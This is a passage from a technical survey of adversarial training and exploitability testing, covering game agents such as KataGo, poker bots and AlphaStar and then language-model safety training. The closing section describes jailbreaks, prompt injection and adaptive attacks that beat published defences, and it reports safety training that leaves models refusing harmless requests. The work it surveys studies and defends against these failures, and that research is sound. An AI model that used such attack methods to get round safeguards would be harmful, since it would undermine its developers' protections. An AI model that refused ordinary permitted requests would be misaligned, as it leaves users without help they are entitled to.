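In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Core War, a game in which short computer programs called *warriors* share one memory and try to make each other crash. A large language model, a neural network that generates text and code, writes the warriors and proposes changes to them. In each round, the algorithm keeps all the previous warriors fixed and searches for a new one that does well in a battle against all of them at once.

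Kumar and colleagues tested the trained warriors against 294 warriors written by people, none of which had been used in training. They first ran only one round, so each new warrior had trained against a single opponent. For 283 of the human warriors, at least one of these specialists won or tied. But a player has to choose one warrior before the battle begins, and the average specialist beat only about 28% of the human warriors.

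With more rounds, individual warriors did better against human-written ones. A long history of opponents can therefore turn narrow specialists into better all-round players. But the human-written warriors tested general ability, because nobody had designed them to beat these particular programs. Measuring how exploitable a finished program is would require a new search for a warrior that beats it.

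Each additional warrior also has less influence on training, since the second opponent makes up half the opposition and the hundredth only a hundredth. This keeps the goal of training stable, but a newly discovered attack has little influence. AlphaStar's selection rule instead gives more games to an opponent that keeps winning, however many others there are.

Separate runs of Digital Red Queen also produced warriors that behaved more and more alike. They may all have been approaching the same good strategy. Even so, a developer who combined several runs to build a varied population would get less variety than the number of runs suggests.

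Poker offers related evidence. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent against a league of its strong past versions, to which they added older versions and deliberately flawed players. In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blind (the standard betting unit) per hand from the flawed players it had trained with, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained only against the league. It also won more from flawed players that neither agent had met. Much of the gain came from remembering previous hands, since hiding them roughly halved its winnings. Such training might help a program like KataGo, which rarely punished its adversary's blunders, but Murgoci and colleagues studied how to exploit opponents, not how to resist attack.

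### DeepNash

DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, looks for an equilibrium without keeping a population of opponents. Stratego players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so good play involves bluffing and unpredictability. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues described the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

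DeepNash learns by self-play, but its reward includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference policy*. In simplified notation, the agent's reward becomes:

r − η · log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η · log[opp(b) / opp_ref(b)]

Here r is the ordinary reward, a is the agent's move and b the opponent's, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent's penalty counts as a gain for the agent, so the game remains zero-sum. Training has three repeated steps:

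1. Fix a reference policy for each player.
2. Train with the changed reward until the policies settle.
3. Make the resulting policies the new references.

The disc game, where ordinary self-play drifts away from the centre, shows why this helps. Suppose the learner also pays a penalty of η/2 times the squared distance from a reference point. (This is simpler than DeepNash's penalty but has a similar effect.) The learner now spirals towards a fixed point, whose distance from the centre is:

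new distance = old distance · η / √(1 + η²)

The old distance is the reference point's distance from the centre. With η = 0.5, each repetition multiplies the distance by about 0.45. Exploitability in this game equals the distance from the centre, so three repetitions reduce it from 1 to about 0.45, then 0.20, then 0.09. The reference is the only old opponent the learner needs to store.

This calculation assumes that learning settles exactly at the fixed point, but DeepNash's neural network can only approximate it. Stratego is also far too large for anyone to calculate the program's exploitability. Perolat and colleagues judged the finished program by its results in matches against other programs and people, which do not measure how it would do against the opponent best able to beat it.

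The method counters cycling. The penalty also preserves some variety by discouraging the agent from abandoning moves that the reference policy still plays. But the network can still misjudge positions that are very rare in its own games.

### Weaknesses that every member shares

If a player picks one policy π_i from a population with probability σ_i at the start of each game, its average score against an adversary is:

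Σ_i σ_i · v(π_i, adversary)

Suppose the population has ten equally likely policies. An attack that always beats one of them and always loses to the other nine averages −0.8 for the adversary. If all ten share the weakness, the attack averages +1, and choosing among them at random gives no protection.

Go programs probably share weaknesses in this way. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also misjudged rings of stones, although it had learned without KataGo's games. Ten more programs trained by ordinary self-play would very likely make the same mistake, and playing them against one another might never reveal it. An exploiter would have to discover the ring attack during training.

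Developers can try to choose a more varied set of opponents. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, compare candidate opponents by how their results rank the policies on the other side. Two candidates count as similar if they do well against the same policies and badly against the same others, even if their moves look different. Selecting opponents from different groups of similar candidates gave better and more varied policies in Pong and two chasing games. But candidates can differ in all their known results and still lose to the same unknown attack.

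Searching for such attacks also takes a lot of compute. Ten independent searches as long as the one that produced the original cyclic adversary would use more compute than KataGo's own training. Starting from an existing adversary takes much less, but the new attack is then likely to resemble the old one.

No published experiment appears to have tested PSRO, an AlphaStar-style league or DeepNash's method against the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence come closest, but each round added only one adversary, whose training continued from the previous one. The later success of the "atari" adversary, which had to discover rings on its own, suggests that exploiters with separate starting points would have added useful variety.

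A league for Go could test whether the weakness persists only because self-play lacks the right opponents. The league's exploiters would start from random play, with no examples of the cyclic attack. If one of them discovered the attack and the main agent then learned a defence that also held against new adversaries, ordinary self-play had probably lacked the right opponents. If the main agent learned to defend against only one variant at a time, as KataGo did, a wider choice of opponents would not be enough to remove the weakness.

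## Testing an agent against opponents it has not met

Developers have to test a finished agent to find out whether a league or any other training method has removed its weaknesses. Counting its wins against a chosen group of opponents measures how well it plays against that group. Searching for the opponent that does best against it measures its exploitability. A computer can complete this search in small games but not in games as large as Go, so failing to find a weakness there doesn't prove that the agent has none.

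### What a win rate can establish

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games against opponents drawn at random from some group and loses none. If it loses each game independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.003:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

If an agent plays n games against a group of opponents without a loss, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it loses at most about 3/n of its games against that group. After 1,000 games without a loss, the limit is about 0.3%.

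The limit applies only to the average loss rate across the group. Suppose one opponent in 10,000 knows an attack that always works, and the agent beats everyone else. Its true loss rate is 0.01%, so it has a 90% chance of playing 1,000 games without a loss. The tester's conclusion about the average would be correct, but anyone who learned the attack could win every game. A test of 30,000 games would probably include the attack at least once, but a test of any length would miss it if nobody in the group knew it.

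The games must also differ from one another. If both players always make the same move in the same position, 1,000 games may all be identical.

Fifty games can be enough to show that an agent has a serious weakness. The cyclic adversary won 36 of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits. Tseng and colleagues report win rates with 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are calculated from the exact probabilities of each possible number of wins. Here the interval runs from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% is a very high loss rate for a superhuman program against an opponent that loses to novices.

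### When the winner is easier to exploit

Direct matches can also make the more exploitable agent look safer. In Leduc poker, an agent that lost only 0.72 units a game to a near-optimal player was slightly more exploitable than random play. Timbers and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared two versions of AlphaZero trained to play Go. The standard version learned to estimate a position's value from the final result of the game, while the other learned from the network's own estimate 25 steps later.

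The standard version won only 23.25% of its games against the other version, which corresponds to a rating 207 Elo points lower. But when the researchers trained an adversary against each version, the standard version lost about 20% of its games and the other lost about 40%. A developer who kept the winner of the match between the two would have chosen the version more vulnerable to a trained adversary.

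### Exact best responses

A computer can calculate the best response to a fixed policy by starting from the final positions and working backwards. At the opponent's turns, it averages over the moves the policy might make. At its own turns, it takes the move with the highest value.

Hidden cards complicate this, because a player must choose the same action in all the situations it cannot tell apart. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets every strong hand but only 20% of weak ones. The player has a middling hand and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against a weak hand and loses 2 against a strong one. The opponent reaches this point with a strong hand with probability 0.5 and with a weak one with probability 0.1, so the two choices contribute:

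call: 0.1 · 2 − 0.5 · 2 = −0.8

fold: −(0.1 + 0.5) · 1 = −0.6

Folding is better because the opponent rarely bluffs. Against an opponent who also bet every weak hand, calling would break even and folding would lose 1 chip each time.

The same calculation works in principle for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, both share up to five more, and the rules fix the size of every bet. But the game has 9.17 × 10^17 states. A computer that examined three billion of them per second would need about ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the calculation practical in four ways:

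1. They organised it around what both players can see, namely the shared cards and the bets. A player may hold any of up to 1,326 private hands at each such point, but the opponent's probabilities are the same for all of them. The program looks these up once, which the researchers estimate made it about 110 times faster.
2. They sorted the hands by strength at the end of the game instead of comparing every pair, which made that step 7.7 times faster.
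3. They treated hands that differ only in suit as the same wherever the suit makes no difference.
4. They divided the work among many processors.

None of these changes is an approximation, so the result is still the exact exploitability. Johanson and colleagues measured more than three dozen poker policies, using ten years of processor time. The policies had been trained on simplified versions of the game that group similar hands together. Finer groupings generally made a policy less exploitable, but the less exploitable policies did not always do better in tournaments. That would make sense if some opponents make errors that a cautious player fails to punish.

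Exact calculation is still impossible in larger games. Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of their chips, has about 10^160, and Go has about 10^170.

### Local best response in poker

Before 2016, researchers could compare no-limit poker programs only by playing them against each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple attack that they call *local best response*. It needs no training, but it does need to know how often the program would take each action with each possible hand. It works as follows:

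1. At the start, treat every hand the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, multiply the probability of each hand by how often the program takes that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Estimate the average profit from each available action, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Take the most profitable action, or fold if none makes a profit.

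The estimated profit from a bet or raise of a chips is:

f · pot + (1 − f) · [w · (pot + a) − (1 − w) · (c + a)]

Here f is the probability that the opponent folds, w is the attacker's chance of winning if the opponent does not fold, and c is the number of chips the attacker must first put in to match the opponent's last bet. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the attacker has no bet to match, and it is considering a bet of 100. If the opponent folds half the time and the attacker wins 30% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 50 + 0.5 · (60 − 70) = 45 chips. If the attacker would win 40% of hands by checking, checking is worth 40 chips. The attacker therefore bets, even though it would usually lose if the opponent called.

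Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test leading programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including two of the top three from 2016. In the competition, the top three had played one another to margins of less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Against local best response, the programs lost several big blinds per hand. Every program they tested was more exploitable than a player who folds every hand and loses only 0.75.

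These programs were still far better than a player who always folds, at least against ordinary opponents. They had learned approximate equilibria of simplified games that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. Local best response acts on the exact cards it holds, and Lisý and Bowling found that grouping hands caused considerably more of the losses than leaving out bet sizes. The programs could approach an equilibrium of the simplified game and still be easy to exploit in the real one.

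### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb from poker, which assumes that the players will stop betting after the current action. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network that learns how good each position is for the attacker. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, freezes the victim and combines the AlphaZero training loop with a search that uses the victim's own policy to choose its replies. The later attack on KataGo used a similar approach. In games with hidden cards, ISMCTS-BR also draws the victim's cards at random at the start of each simulated line of play, with the probabilities implied by the victim's policy and earlier actions.

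The researchers first tested the method on policies whose exploitability they could calculate. The table gives the losses they measured in limit hold'em, summed over both seats, in thousandths of a big blind.

| Policy under attack | Local best response | Learned best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
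| Acts at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Local best response does slightly better than the learned attack against the player that always calls, because it assumes nobody bets again, which is true of that opponent. Against random play, it achieves only about 65% of the possible gain, while the learned attack achieves 90%. In several smaller games, the learned attack also achieves 95% to 99.9% of the exact value against policies from ten rounds of CFR+, an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium.

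In Go, the victims were the two versions of AlphaZero, which searched with 800 simulations per move. In its own search, the attacker predicted their replies using only their networks. The first adversaries, which won 20% and 40% of games, had trained directly against victims at full strength.

Timbers and colleagues then trained the adversary in stages, first against AlphaZero with 1 simulation, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This raised the results to around 90%.

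### Why every learned attack gives only a lower bound

An adversary that plays legal moves can never do better on average than the best response, because the best response is by definition the best policy available. If an attack finds an adversary d, then:

v* − v(π, d) ≤ v* − v(π, b(π)) = exploitability(π)

The left side is what the tester measures, and the true exploitability may be much larger.

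Lisý and Bowling's results against a player who always calls show how much larger a player's true weakness can be than the weakness an attack finds. With the competition's stack of 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything whenever it is more likely than not to win. This gains about 50 big blinds per hand. When the researchers allowed local best response only to fold or call, it gained nothing. When they let it bet the size of the pot or everything it had, it gained 34 big blinds per hand, because it bet too early and sometimes lost hands in which it had been ahead. When they made it call during the first two rounds, it gained 49.

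The 2016 version of Slumbot, the runner-up in that year's competition, produced a similar range of results:

| Attack on Slumbot | Slumbot's loss per hand (big blinds) |
|---|---|
| Local best response, folding or calling only | 0.52 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes | 0.76 |
| Learned best response, pot-sized and all-in bets | 1.26 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes from the third round only | 3.76 |
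| Local best response, pot-sized and all-in bets from the third round only | 4.02 |

The learned attack exposed less than a third of the loss that the simplest kind of attack exposed after its designers had restricted it sensibly. The comparison is inexact because Timbers and colleagues attacked a reproduction of Slumbot instead of the original. A tester who had tried only the first attack might have concluded that Slumbot was less exploitable than a player who always folds.

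Lower bounds also make it hard to compare agents. Standard AlphaZero looked safer than the other version against the first adversaries in Go (20% versus 40%). But the gradual approach then produced results far above both figures, so the difference may reflect how well each adversary happened to learn. To prove that one agent is less exploitable than another, a tester needs an upper bound on the first agent's exploitability, which a trained adversary cannot provide.

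The nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo similarly made some victims look more robust than they were. Adversary 9 beat victims 5, 6 and 8, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that these victims were no more robust than the last one and had done well only because their own adversaries got stuck during training.

Testers are less likely to pass a vulnerable agent if they run several different attacks and report the most damaging result. They can also test each attack on an agent with a known weakness. In chess, the learned attack achieved only about 90% of the possible score against an opponent that moved at random, so its failure against a strong program would be weak evidence that the program is safe.

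### Matches open to the public

Human opponents can test an agent with ideas that did not come from its own training. In 2019, OpenAI let anyone challenge its Dota 2 program over several days. Berner and colleagues reported that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

A public test like this can reveal weaknesses that a league misses, especially if players can return and share what they learned. But most of the teams were just trying to win at Dota 2. They had only a few days to study the program, and they could not run it millions of times on their own computers. The result is good evidence that the program is strong against the public, but limited evidence of how it would do against the opponent best able to beat it.

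DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the official StarCraft II server, where it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. It played anonymously, which made the comparison with human players fairer because opponents played as they normally would. But anonymity also kept them from preparing for AlphaStar or recognising its habits from earlier games, as someone looking for a hidden weakness would want to do.

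Ordinary human opponents can miss a serious weakness in an agent, as they did in Go. JBXKata005 was the strongest program on the KGS server when Pelrine used the cyclic attack to beat it almost every time. Games against one person who knew about the attack revealed far more about the program's weakness than games against many good players who did not.

### Searching for bad starting situations

A tester can also look for situations that an agent handles badly, without training a new opponent to reach them. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, a method for doing this, and applied it to TiZero, an agent that learned simulated 11-a-side football largely through self-play.

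MADRID looks for situations with high *regret*, meaning that TiZero does much worse than a better policy would. Nobody knows the best policy for this game, so MADRID compares TiZero with a set of *reference policies*. Regret is a better guide than the number of goals conceded because it excludes hopeless situations. If the reference policy scores on 70% of attempts and TiZero on 20%, the difference is 50 percentage points. If neither can score, the difference is zero.

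The search works as follows:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball, and keep a separate grid for each reference policy.
2. Pick a stored situation and change it slightly.
3. Play from the new situation and estimate TiZero's regret.
4. Store the situation if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its cell.

MADRID fills every cell, so it maps errors across the pitch. A search that kept only the worst situation might return many versions of one error. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that MADRID found failures including poor finishing and offside errors.

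The regret estimate depends on the quality of the reference policies. If they all make the same error as TiZero, the measured regret is zero and the search discards the situation. A situation that the search keeps may also never arise in a match that begins at kick-off, and Lan and colleagues' altered Go positions had the same limitation. MADRID can show that an agent plays a situation badly, but a tester still needs an opponent to show that someone can bring it about.

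Opponents and starting situations can also interact. Samvelyan gives an example with three opponents and four environments, in which each number is the agent's regret:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
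| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Opponent C has the highest average regret across environments, and environment 3 has the highest average across opponents. A tester who chose each separately would measure a regret of 0.4 and miss the regret of 0.6 against opponent A in environment 1. Samvelyan uses the example to argue for choosing the opponent and environment together during training, but the argument applies equally to testing.

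### What a test report should state

A report that an adversary won 5% of games means little unless it describes the adversary. The table lists what readers need to know, with a case that shows why.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attacker's compute | In Leduc poker, always folding and a policy from seven rounds of CFR+ have almost the same exploitability (1 and 1.01), but an adversary needs more training to exploit the second. |
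| Attacker's access | The cyclic adversary trained with access to KataGo's network and won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero. Pelrine, who could adjust to Leela Zero's moves, won six of nine. |
| Attacker's starting point | An adversary that continued from an early copy found the gift attack, while those that continued from finished cyclic adversaries kept using rings. |
| Number of attempts | The best of five adversaries won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass, but the average over eight later runs was only slightly above 50%. |
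| Whether the attack adapted to the defence | The original adversary won 5.9% of games against the May 2023 KataGo without search. After training against that network, it won 47% even at 4,096 visits. |
| Agent's search budget | The passing adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but could not exploit it at 32 visits. |
| Results on opponents kept out of training | Victim 9 usually beat the earlier adversaries in its series, but the new "atari" adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. |

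An opponent is no longer a fair test of an agent once developers have trained the agent against it. For example, KataGo defeated the gift adversary after training on its attack, which is evidence that the repair worked, but not that KataGo could resist an unknown attack. Developers can also spoil a test by using its results to choose between versions of an agent, which Vinitsky and colleagues avoided by using held-out tests.

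Reports of failed attacks should include how the adversary's win rate changed during training. An adversary whose win rate is still rising when training ends has not reached its limit, and one whose win rate is flat may not have either, since the cyclic adversary improved suddenly after a long period of little progress.

The importance of a worst-case result depends partly on who can reach the agent. Timbers and colleagues suggest that ordinary match results may deserve more attention if attackers have little opportunity to probe the agent. This is reasonable for a program that plays a few supervised matches, but less so for one that anyone can download or challenge online.

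### Three possible pass marks

A test also needs a standard for passing. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness for Go programs, any of which could serve as that standard.

An agent is *human robust* if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. The standard suits Go well because amateurs can see how to save a ring that KataGo loses, and one clear example is enough to show that an agent fails. The developers' repaired KataGo networks, victim 9, and the transformer all fail. The standard is harder to apply to tasks where people have no comparable skill, such as controlling the joints of a four-legged robot. An agent can also meet it while making errors that people make too, even if an adversary could exploit those errors in every game.

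An agent has *training-compute robustness* if training an adversary to beat it takes a large amount of compute. To use this as a pass mark, a tester would have to fix the amount of compute, the required win rate, and the agent's search budget. The "atari" adversary took little compute to train and usually beat victim 9 at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096, so the same attack could count as a success or a failure depending on the search budget.

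Measuring the attacker's compute as a share of the agent's can also be misleading. If a developer doubled an agent's training compute without changing how it played, the share would halve, but the attack would take as much compute as before. The absolute amount matters more to an attacker. It also depends on what attackers can reuse, since fine-tuning an existing adversary can take much less compute than training a new one. Someone may always find an attack that needs less compute, so the most efficient known attack gives an upper limit on the compute required.

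Tseng and colleagues describe their third definition, *inference-compute robustness*, as more speculative. It requires an agent to be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by using more compute while it plays. KataGo comes close to meeting this definition against the gift attack, which quickly lost its effect above 1,024 visits. The 2022 KataGo clearly fails to meet it against the cyclic attack, because it still lost most of its games with about 2,400 times as much search.

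More search helps only when an agent has time for it, and a robot reacting to a push may not. How much it appears to help also depends on which adversary the tester uses. More search almost eliminated victim 9's losses to the "atari" adversary, but not its losses to adversary 9.

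## Language models trained against attackers

Developers also train language models against attackers. The attacker writes text meant to make the model misbehave, and the model learns to resist it. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get help with something the developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, a third party puts instructions into material the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page or an email.

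Most of the terms used for games also apply to language models. The attacker and the defender are the players, and the defender's policy gives the probability of each possible reply to a text. A text exploits a hidden weakness if it would cause a harmful reply but the attackers used in training never produce it. Testing a model on a fixed list of known attacks is like playing it against familiar opponents. An adaptive attack is a search for a best response.

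### Where the comparison with games breaks down

| | Go | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Both players have the same task | One player attacks, the other replies |
| Moves | At most 361 points, or a pass | Any text |
| Result | The rules decide it | A person or another model judges the reply |
| Defender's aim | Win | Refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones |

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^188 different texts of 40 tokens, compared with about 10^170 decision points in Go. Most of these texts are nonsense, but training can still cover only a tiny share of the meaningful ones.

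Developers usually use another neural network as the judge, and it also makes errors. *Position* (2025), an essay on attacks against machine learning systems, argues that the problems these attacks pose are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for earlier systems. One reason is that a general-purpose model has no single task to protect.

Training has to reward the defending model for answering harmless requests as well as for avoiding harmful answers. If only harmful answers counted, a model that refused every request would have zero exploitability, but it would be useless.

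### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, apply self-play to safety training. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

1. Draw a request from a set in which half are harmful and half are harmless. The harmless ones resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
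2. In half of the cases, have the model play the attacker and rewrite the request. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing the intent. The other requests stay as they are.
3. Have the same model play the defender and reply. Each role reasons privately first, and the other role sees only the final text.
4. Have a separate classifier, WildGuard, judge whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
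5. Reward both roles and update the one network that plays them.

The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker receives the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
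| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

When half the requests are harmful, a defender that always refuses averages +1, while one that handles every request correctly averages +2. Without the reward for correct refusals and answers, both would average +1, so training would not favor the useful model.

The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the original intent, and both roles earn one for following the required format. These extra rewards are not zero-sum.

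### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two policies reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. The proof concerns a simplified game in which an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and a refusal scores 0. If any prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's score at −1. Always refusing would score at least 0, so the defender could gain by switching to that policy, which means the two policies were not in equilibrium.

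As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and a "safe" reply here means one that the reward model scores as safe. The simplified game can also have an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. If some prompts have no better reply than a refusal and the attacker sends only those, neither player gains by changing strategy. Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests to prevent this.

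*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out another gap in the guarantee, which covers only the average reply to a prompt. A defender that scores +1 on 60% of its replies to a prompt and −1 on the rest averages +0.2, even though 40% of those replies are unsafe. Wen and colleagues aim for a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This would rule out hidden weaknesses if a safe reply always exists. But they note that nobody can generally compute such an equilibrium for a large language model. Their method approximates it by training the attacker and defender in turn, so the defender still learns only from prompts that arise in training.

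### Results on attacks kept out of training

Liu and colleagues tested their models with three published attack methods not used in training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against three versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, before and after self-play training. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model size | X-Teaming (several turns) | PAIR (one turn) | AutoDAN (one turn) |
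|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| 7 | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| 14 | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

The training helped in all nine cases, so its benefits extended beyond the attacks the model had invented itself. But X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. Each training game was one request and one reply, so the models had no practice with attacks that develop over a conversation. All three attack methods are also general-purpose, and an attack developed specifically against Self-RedTeam might do better.

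Liu and colleagues also trained copies of the 14-billion-parameter model against a fixed set of attacks. They trained some of these copies on ordinary conversations as well, to preserve their general abilities. In the table, WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of attacks, and the harmless requests are ones that look suspicious. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the win rate on an instruction-following test.

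| Training | WildJailbreak success | DAN success | Harmless requests answered | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play gave much better protection against the WildJailbreak attacks, but the requests used in self-play also came from WildJailbreak, which may have made this test easier. Once training included ordinary conversations, self-play had no advantage on DAN.

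The model trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful replies in training, but it did worse on other attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender also became narrow, using a single tactic in 86.3% of their attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. These results match those from games, where training against one fixed opponent also produced specialists.

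Safety training can also create a weakness by making a model refuse harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 by self-play without private reasoning, the model answered 52.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.4%. With private reasoning and ordinary conversations in training, it answered 93.6%. LLM-LAT, a different form of adversarial training, almost eliminated the same model's harmful answers, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests answered in another test from 92.4% to 0.4%.

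In Liu's game, the attacker scores better for provoking a refusal to a harmless request than for getting a helpful answer. The original Llama model rarely refused harmless requests, so training introduced this error. In Go, such a loss of ordinary skill would show up in match results, but it would not show up in a safety test that contains only harmful requests.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

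A defence that does well against existing attacks can still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the 12 defenses relied on training a model with examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, from a reported 2% to 96%. They succeeded in every case against the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

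Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. In a smaller comparison, an automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge do not explain the results. They gave the attackers a large amount of compute to test whether each defence could fail, not how much compute an attack would need. They also kept each defence's own tests where possible, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

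According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks fails because real attackers are not limited to that set. They point to research on image recognition, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it kept producing new attacks against the current model. Even then, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training.

Nasr and colleagues did not test Self-RedTeam, which keeps producing new attacks. They did test Data Sentinel, a detector also trained against an opponent that tried to defeat it, and the adaptive attack bypassed it in every case. Training against an attacker that adapts is therefore not enough if that attacker explores too little.

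Some of these weaknesses existed before the defence was added. Three of the 12 defences only add instructions to the model's prompt, and Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with those instructions and the types that worked without them.

### Model size and the cost of defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's protection against attacks changes with its size and with the compute spent on attack and defense. They mostly used language models adapted to sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. On these tasks, an attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer into a wrong one, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging a reply.

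Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. In a test with film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion). But in the spam test, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they produced 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection, but more compute.

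The researchers also changed the attack after training:

| Change to the attack | Effect of the earlier training |
|---|---|
| Weaker method | Models of every size resisted it better |
| Stronger method | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, with less benefit for large ones |
| Hostile text slightly before the end of the prompt instead of at the end | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones benefited less |
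| Hostile text at the start of the prompt | No model gained reliable protection |

Larger models therefore did better when the text appeared in a slightly different place, but not when the change was large. The repaired KataGo networks also lost to variants of the attacks they had been trained against.

To compare costs, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. The relationship was roughly:

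attack compute = k · (defence compute)^s

Here k depends on the model. If s were 1, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to double its own. In the spam test, s was below 1 for every model size. With s = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's compute would force the attacker only to double its own. The attacker's advantage was even greater when it used a method the defender had not trained against.

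Larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a very large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But the experiments do not show that this will happen, and they include only one test of a model that writes answers.

The formula compares how compute use grows, not total compute. Howe's attacker had to use compute on each text separately. The Go adversaries took far more compute to train than KataGo's repairs did, but once trained, they could win many games with the same attack.

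### Separate attackers and many defenders

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is not a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time.

AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce nonsense, because nonsense is neither a proper refusal nor a useful answer. The defender then gets little practice against more serious attacks. In AdvGame, the attacker instead earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one.

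*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes another method that trains an attacker and a defender together, in stages. *ACEA* (2026) notes that these methods provide no common arena where any attacker can face any defender, so it is hard to tell which works best.

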